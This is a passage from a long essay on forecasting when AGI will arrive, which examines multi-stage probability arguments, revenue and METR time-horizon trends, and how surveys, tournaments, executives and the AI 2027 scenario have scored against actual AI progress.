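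The product is very sensitive to small errors, though. The ten figures multiply to the same result as ten steps of 58% each. Ten steps of 79% would give about 10%, and ten steps of 90% would give 35%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that readers tend to find middling probabilities reasonable, so a slight underestimate at each step can pass unnoticed and make the product far too low. The online explainer *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a person can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, including things that go on to happen. Its example is Nate Silver's division of Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%.

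Silver's mistake was probably to judge the later stages as they looked at the outset. Once Trump had won the early contests, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. Similarly, a world that had already invented AGI algorithms and made them cheap to run would invest heavily in chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their figures already allow for much faster factory building in such a world, and for higher risks of war and regulation. Sanders later agreed with a critic that their odds of a derailing war over Taiwan might have relied too heavily on where chips are made today.

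Getting the conditional probabilities right doesn't help if a step isn't necessary. Paul Christiano raised this objection in a long exchange under the paper, comparing the method to a mistake about sums. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to fall above or below their average, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2, because a high value in one makes up for a low value in another. Better algorithms can likewise make up for a shortage of chips, and more intelligent software can work with clumsier robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had considered a wide range of computing needs, and that by "derail" they meant only a delay past 2043. These answers remove some of the double counting, but they don't cover every way in which success at one step could make another easier.

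The biggest omission may be AI that speeds up its own development. Christiano argued that AI could take over much of research and development before it could do physical jobs, and could then help develop the robots, chips and remaining software. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer doubted that this feedback would be so fast, because learning from the real world takes time, and said this was probably the main disagreement. Sanders told another critic that the paper had not assigned explicit probabilities to some scenarios the critic raised, and that including them would produce "much higher numbers".

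A forecaster of fast progress can inflate the probability of AGI by thinking of new ways for it to arrive, as easily as a sceptic can shrink it by thinking of new requirements. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each route is 5%, that chance falls to 40%.

The paper is also much less conservative about capability than its title suggests. It gives a 60% chance that, by 2043, someone will invent algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. Most of the drop from there to its 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI comes from cost, production and the state of the world. Sanders thought AGI by 2043 was far more likely than transformative AGI by then, and the paper gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. The 0.4% is therefore mainly a forecast of AI's impact,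 and people misuse it when they quote it against forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

### When the trend points to early dates

Sanders also made a financial argument. If an AI company had a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years, that chance would be worth around $10 trillion, but no company was investing, hiring or being valued on anything like that scale. By 2026 some people thought the financial evidence supported shorter timelines instead. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argued that someone who distrusts theory and wants solid data should no longer expect AGI to take very long. Forecasting an early date can now be "conservative" in the sense of resting on few contestable assumptions, because it can be based on measured performance and on what customers pay for AI. Very long timelines would require revenue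 growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts that.

Expert opinion about the economy fits Schubert's argument less well. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even if AI had outperformed top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. Schubert gave this little weight because he doubted they had thought much about the question. A commenter replied that the institute appeared to have picked economists who work on AI's effects, and that 3.5% might be double the growth they would otherwise expect. The survey covered the economic effects of rapid AI progress, so it is poor evidence about whether that progress will happen.

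Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, attacked the extrapolation itself. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300 in three years. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, but the world economy produces about $111 trillion a year. Bouchard concluded that a trend is worth extrapolating only if we can explain what causes it and what might stop it.

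At that rate, revenue would overtake world output in about 2030, so the trend has to break by roughly then. This doesn't show that it will break before AI can do most intellectual work. One commenter estimated that AI earning about $6 trillion a year could replace all the world's knowledge work, and the same trend passes that level in early 2029. The sceptic's case therefore depends on growth slowing well before the size of the world economy forces it to.

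Past companies give some reason to expect growth to slow. According to investor data quoted in the discussion, the growth rates of fast-growing software firms tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. On that pattern, a company growing at Anthropic's rate would be growing by roughly 18–75% a year after five more doublings, when its revenue would be near $1 trillion. Aaron Staley noted on LessWrong that the vaccine maker Moderna multiplied its revenue by 2.5 in one quarter of 2021 before its growth collapsed, while the chip maker Nvidia was still doubling every year after passing $100 billion. Anthropic itself reportedly projected revenue of $150 billion for 2029, far below the trend line. Expecting growth to slow is therefore a normal business forecast, and Schubert's argument works only against people who expect it to slow very sharply.

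His other trend is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which produces the estimates, had recently found the time horizon doubling about every three months. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are unreliable. For a large group of its tasks, METR had about three successful human attempts per task. It recruited most of the people through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own software, its engineers worked 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits. Models also succeeded on fewer than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which more closely resemble real work.

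If every recorded human time is too long by the same factor, the measured rate of progress doesn't change. Even a tenfold error would delay a milestone by only 3.3 doublings, or ten months if the doubling time is three months. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't uniform. Suppose that tasks recorded as taking 1 hour actually take an expert 30 minutes, while tasks recorded as taking 16 hours take 2 hours. An apparent rise of four doublings would be a rise of two, and progress would be half as fast as it looks. Nobody has shown that the distortion is this large, but METR's published error bars don't rule it out, because they leave out uncertainty in the human times.

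One of METR's researchers also explains in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months involve working with other people, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates are becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as AI systems exhaust the available tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is only about a month of progress at the recent pace. Uncertainty about the shape of the trend is a bigger problem for anyone extending it several years. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that the measurements aren't enough to determine that shape.

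A forecaster who predicts a slowdown from the same data has the same problem. Early in 2026 a team at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the apparent exponential was an S-curve about to flatten. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* recounts that, on the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential. One badly timed prediction doesn't rule out a plateau, but it shows that knowing every exponential ends eventually is little help in predicting when.

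Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) proposes a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has run for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of running for at least t more. Rapid AI progress has lasted seven years, counting from 2019, so it has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two. He thinks anyone who expects it to stop sooner should either offer a model of AI progress or explain why the rule doesn't apply.

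The rule can also be used against him. AGI has been absent for the roughly 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop. By the same formula, that absence has a 70/80 chance of lasting another ten years, which leaves a 12.5% chance of AGI by 2036. The trend in AI progress has a 7/17 chance, or 41%, of lasting the same ten years. Both answers can be right if the trend can run for a decade without reaching AGI, or if AGI needs something that the trend doesn't measure. Lindy's Law also assumes that people encounter a process at a random point in its life, but they may be paying attention to AI because its growth is at its most spectacular.

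Schubert is right that a forecaster who predicts an imminent break in a steady, well-measured trend should give a reason for it. But a forecaster who uses the trend to predict a date for AGI also has to justify which point on the curve counts as AGI. In forecasts for the next year or two, the burden of proof therefore falls mainly on people who expect capability to stall. Over a decade, it becomes doubtful that the trend will continue, and both sides need to explain what is driving it.

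### What follows from not knowing

Some people avoid giving any such account by saying that the future of AI is too uncertain to forecast. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, named the mistake that often follows, which is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. People often make the same mistake about timelines when they treat "nobody knows" as a reason to believe "not soon".

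Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would bring and that nobody can foresee the results of AI. Cowen called human extinction from AI a "distant possibility", as he did every other specific future. His stronger point was that disasters are easier to describe than the many ways in which a society adapts, so people who argue about them at length talk themselves into pessimism. This is a good reason to discount a vivid scenario, but it doesn't establish how much to discount it, and Cowen gave no probability.

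Alexander tried to find more defensible versions of the argument. One could use a base rate, since no major invention has ever killed everyone. But counting the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor would be just as easy, and would give a rate close to 100%. Another version could count possible outcomes and treat extinction as one among a hundred. But listing outcomes doesn't make them equally likely, and anyone can shrink extinction's share by adding harmless ones. A third could assume that whatever nobody has proved is false. Alexander compares this with the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people assumed, for lack of studies, that the virus didn't spread between humans.

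His own suggestion, to give a statement a probability of 50% when we know nothing about it, is also flawed. Someone who knows nothing about the date of AGI can't give 50% each to "before 2035", "between 2035 and 2050" and "after 2050", because the three add up to 150%. The probabilities depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose two people are sure only that AGI is between 1 and 100 years away. One treats every year as equally likely and gives the next ten years about a 9% chance. The other is unsure even whether the wait will be years or decades, so treats each doubling of the wait as equally likely and gives the same ten years 50%. Both can honestly say they have no idea when AGI will come, but each still has to justify the choice of scale.

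## How capability forecasts have scored

The choice of starting point matters less once forecasts can be compared with what happened. Since 2016, several groups have collected AI forecasts precise enough to score, from superforecasters, AI researchers, enthusiasts and the general public. Most errors have been underestimates of what AI would be able to do. But the forecasts cover only a few years, and many of the questions measure nearly the same thing.

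### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, and it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views on threats to humanity could persuade each other. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

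The main AI result rests on four of the questions. Three were about how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

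| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So these forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate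 technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. Their better AI scores may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field when it was doing unusually well.

The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", but no evidence that they beat "the trend continues". By that standard neither group showed skill, though "no change" would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

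### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

In 2016, Katja Grace's project AI Impacts had put similar questions to 352 AI researchers who had published at two leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, acknowledged that experts in politics had forecast less accurately than crude extrapolation. It also noted that many of the survey's milestones should arrive within a decade, allowing a check on how reliable the researchers were.

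In 2023, Alexander checked the survey's forecasts for 32 milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers had put six of them too early and six too late, and most of the others had not yet come due. They were exactly right that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. They had also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but neither had happened.

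AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with 738 researchers, most of them new. By 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the new median forecast and none had arrived later. No milestone could yet have been late, because the earliest date the researchers gave for any of them was 2024.

A fairer test uses the researchers' stated uncertainty. Alexander found that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If they were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey, though, which shows that the researchers didn't know what their field had already achieved but doesn't test their foresight. Among the remaining 29 milestones, at least five arrived that early. ChatGPT achieved five milestones three months after the survey closed, when the researchers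 had expected them to take between four and ten years. The researchers did underestimate progress, but most of the evidence comes from ChatGPT.

The forecasters were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

Their dates for human-level AI are less reliable still, because small changes in wording move them by decades. In 2016 the median date was 2061 when the survey asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when it asked about automating every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports dates of 2047 and 2116 from the 2023 survey. A year earlier, before ChatGPT, they had been 2060 and 2164.

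Some of this could be due to who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 15% of about 20,000 invited researchers took part in 2023, and that those who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect human-level AI sooner. That would make the survey's dates slightly too late. Both effects are probably small compared with the 69-year gap between answers to two versions of one question. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

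### A year of bullish forecasts, scored on time

If most people underestimate AI, people who expect fast progress should forecast it more accurately. The website AI Digest tested this in a survey that opened in late 2024 and asked what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and 421 people answered. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results and reported that half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years.

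The survey covered five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 0 matches the code an AI starts with and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Scores on the other four are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
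| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. Some forecasters had reasoned that AI companies optimise their models for SWE-Bench and that scores usually climb fast in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and isn't sure why scores stopped near 80%. On Cybench, some forecasters had expected companies not to publicise high scores, because having models that are good at hacking would bring the companies scrutiny.

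The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. It was accurate partly because some respondents had seen the year's biggest surprise before 2025 began. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures, which raised the overall median to 40%.

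Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill.

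People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A person can expect high benchmark scores and still think AGI is decades away, because the benchmarks may leave out most of what human work requires. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Scores for 2025 therefore can't show which of them is right about when AGI will arrive.

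### Revenue, concern and other impacts

The same bullish group underestimated AI companies' sales. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue depends on adoption, so this was a forecast of AI's impact.

Part of the error came from the survey itself. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct starting point would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly two-fifths of the gap. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

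The pattern continued in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which came close to the actual pace overall, forecast revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may turn out too high.

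Other impacts have been slower. The AI Digest group expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right. Someone who forecast fast growth in capability and revenue but slow change in the wider economy would have done well on all of these questions.

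### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel expected. AI passed 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year early.

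In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, measured as the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

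The panel appears to have extended the long-run trend after a faster one had replaced it. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for tasks that AI completes half the time had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the 80% time horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what experts and superforecasters predicted. Todd describes a similar mistake. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two rates.

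Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third of 421 in the AI Digest survey, despite being too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. Cotra then forecast in January 2026, as explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with a one in five chance that this task length would exceed about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case progress had sped up.

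Seven weeks later, Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours in February. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and ten months of the year remained.

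Cotra had also picked ten concrete tasks and estimated the chance that AI could do each by the end of 2026, giving five about 80% and the other five about 20%. The August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026) graded them as follows.

| Field | Task given about 80% | By August | Task given about 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
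| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

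Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected, but the table suggests the forecasts were more accurate than that. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. If AI produced the four-minute film and nothing else changed, the result would match the forecast exactly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, did rise faster than Cotra expected. It stood at 154 in January, and Cotra forecast 169 by the end of the year, but *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a new record of 174.

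Scoring forecasts early creates the same bias here as in the 2022 researcher survey. A record score can't fall, so a forecast for December can prove too low in May, but it can't prove too high until December. Todd's October review and Cotra's March revision were therefore more likely to find underestimates than overestimates. A forecast that AI beat by seven months was still wrong, but a list of such forecasts is one-sided. The AI Digest benchmark forecasts were scored on time, and their results were more mixed.

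Superforecasters are no longer always the most cautious group either. In the spring 2026 survey, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They also gave the earliest date, 2028, for AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to calling them bullish for that in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Many of them thought the test favoured AI and an early win would mean little. That could be a fair criticism of the test, but it also shows that an early date for a benchmark doesn't always reflect high expectations of AI.

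### The 2054 forecast and the Riemann hypothesis

The largest miss on record concerns mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the respondents' median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize.

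One of the seven was the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The median forecast was about 28 years too late.

Other forecasts also counted AI assistance, so they apply even if Alpöge's guidance means that AI didn't solve the problem alone. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%. The proof clearly meets that description, 14 years before the deadline. The median forecast was above 50%, but nobody who gave it was preparing for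 AI to do this in 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance by December 2027.

A median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been. If they thought an unsolved problem had the same chance of being solved each year, a median 30 years away would imply a chance of just under 5% in the first two years. That is surprising, but less so than "28 years too late" suggests. Researchers in earlier surveys forecast when AI would meet a lower bar, proving theorems worthy of a top journal. Those surveyed in 2016 expected this in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. Alexander couldn't count either forecast as an error in 2023, because AI had not yet met the bar, so the 2016 survey's balanced record applied only to its nearer dates.

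Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, and the record supports them on that point. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making original discoveries. In mathematics that gap closed quickly. Other fields may differ, since few have a computer program that can check whether an answer is right.

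### How many independent observations there are

These exercises include dozens of AI questions but far fewer independent tests of the forecasters. When language models improve, scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading rise together. Epoch AI notes that performance on the five AI Digest benchmarks is closely correlated, perhaps because they measure a single underlying capability. If so, a forecaster who misjudged that capability would be wrong about all five.

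By a standard formula, n questions whose errors all correlate with each other by ρ carry as much information about the average error as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. Nobody has measured ρ for these forecasts. If it were 0.5, four questions would be equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, twenty would be equivalent to 1.9, and no number of questions would be equivalent to more than 2.

The 2022 tournament favours the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether its four AI outcomes were independent. If they were, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000. That likelihood ratio of 65 would move someone who trusted the two groups equally to 98% confidence in the experts. If the four outcomes amounted to a single observation of average strength, the ratio would be about 2.8, and the same person would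 reach only 74%.

The record contains two surprises about capability, or three at most, if errors with the same cause are counted together. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than almost anyone had expected, which explains most of the errors in the tournament and in the 2022 researcher survey. Progress sped up again from 2024, which explains the misses on FrontierMath, competitive programming and time horizons. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 may count as a third surprise, because even people who foresaw high test scores did not expect them, but they may be a further result of the 2024 speed-up. Revenue adds some separate evidence about adoption.

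The direction of the errors is weak evidence of a lasting bias. If forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, two independent errors would be in the same direction half the time, and three would be a quarter of the time. The size of the errors is better evidence, since AI repeatedly reached levels that careful people had thought very unlikely. But all of this evidence comes from about four years in which progress accelerated, and anyone inclined to expect fast progress will look skilful in such a period.

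Question writers also influence the result, because they tend to be interested in AI and to ask about tasks where progress seems possible. Cotra admits choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead graded the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September had come true. Most of the misses were company leaders' forecasts of faster change. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

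Wording can bias a survey in either direction. An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario came close to AGI, leaving sceptics without a suitable answer. The question also asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario, which is different from the scenario's probability. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

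The record is still evidence against assuming that forecasts of slow capability progress are safer when they look one to three years ahead. It is much less useful for judging forecasts that look decades ahead. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks to humanity, so the better short-range forecasters had no shared view of those risks for others to adopt.

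The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

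## Where fast forecasts have failed

The surveys and tournaments mostly underestimated AI, but the predictions reported in newspapers often overestimated it. Some of the best-known of these predictions came from people who build AI. Their mistakes are a better argument for caution than the failed promises of the 1950s, because they had already seen modern AI at work.

### Radiologists, self-driving cars and code

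In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. The five-year forecast was wrong. By 2021 programs could match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as looking for one condition on one kind of scan, but none could read the full range of scans that radiologists do. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans.

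Hinton's career advice turned out worse than his forecast. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. At the end of 2025, about eight years after that deadline, a Tesla owner reported a similar trip, from Los Angeles to South Carolina, supervising the software but never taking over from it. In April 2019, Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla's robotaxis did not begin carrying passengers until June 2025, with a handful of cars in Austin and an employee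 in each.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The original date was wrong on any ordinary reading, but nobody can say by how much because there is no agreed test for "smarter". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026 but withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. The next month, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked AI models to design new tests of AI and found none of them useful.

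In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. This was false on both dates for the world's programmers as a whole, though for some of them it was only late. Narayanan, who is skeptical of fast forecasts, wrote in a 2026 Substack note that many companies and teams had by then more or less reached 100%. The expected consequences did not follow. Those companies still need software engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are any better off.

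These predictions are famous partly because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions fail. They also came from people with something to gain. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in 2025 that the need to raise money pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises. These failures are a reason to discount the dates executives give, but they are weak evidence about forecasters who publish their reasoning and have nothing to sell.

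### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives a better test because it made numerical predictions in advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each quantity, where 1 means that the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

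| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Faster growth | Behind pace |

The overall grade depends on how the results are averaged. Grouping predictions by category gives 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and, to their credit, preferred the lower figures.

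The time horizon result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 had only the published curve, and by August some thought it had been refuted. OpenAI's GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on LessWrong, pointed out that the curve showed 4 hours by the end of the year. The curve was wrong about December, but METR measured just over 3 hours the following May, so progress was several months behind the curve.

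Another fast scenario missed by a similar margin. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very rapid progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments suggested that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without the large jump the arguments had suggested. On METR's very uncertain central estimate, AI passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than in the fast scenario.

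Errors of this size look less serious beside those of cautious forecasters. If the world moves at 65–75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario was too fast by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. In spring 2026 the experts on the LEAP panel forecast time horizons that fitted a doubling every seven months, when the recent doubling time was about four months or less, so they were too slow by a factor of at least 1.75. *AI 2027* was wrong by less, although the panel's error is on a single measure, one on which AI has done unusually well.

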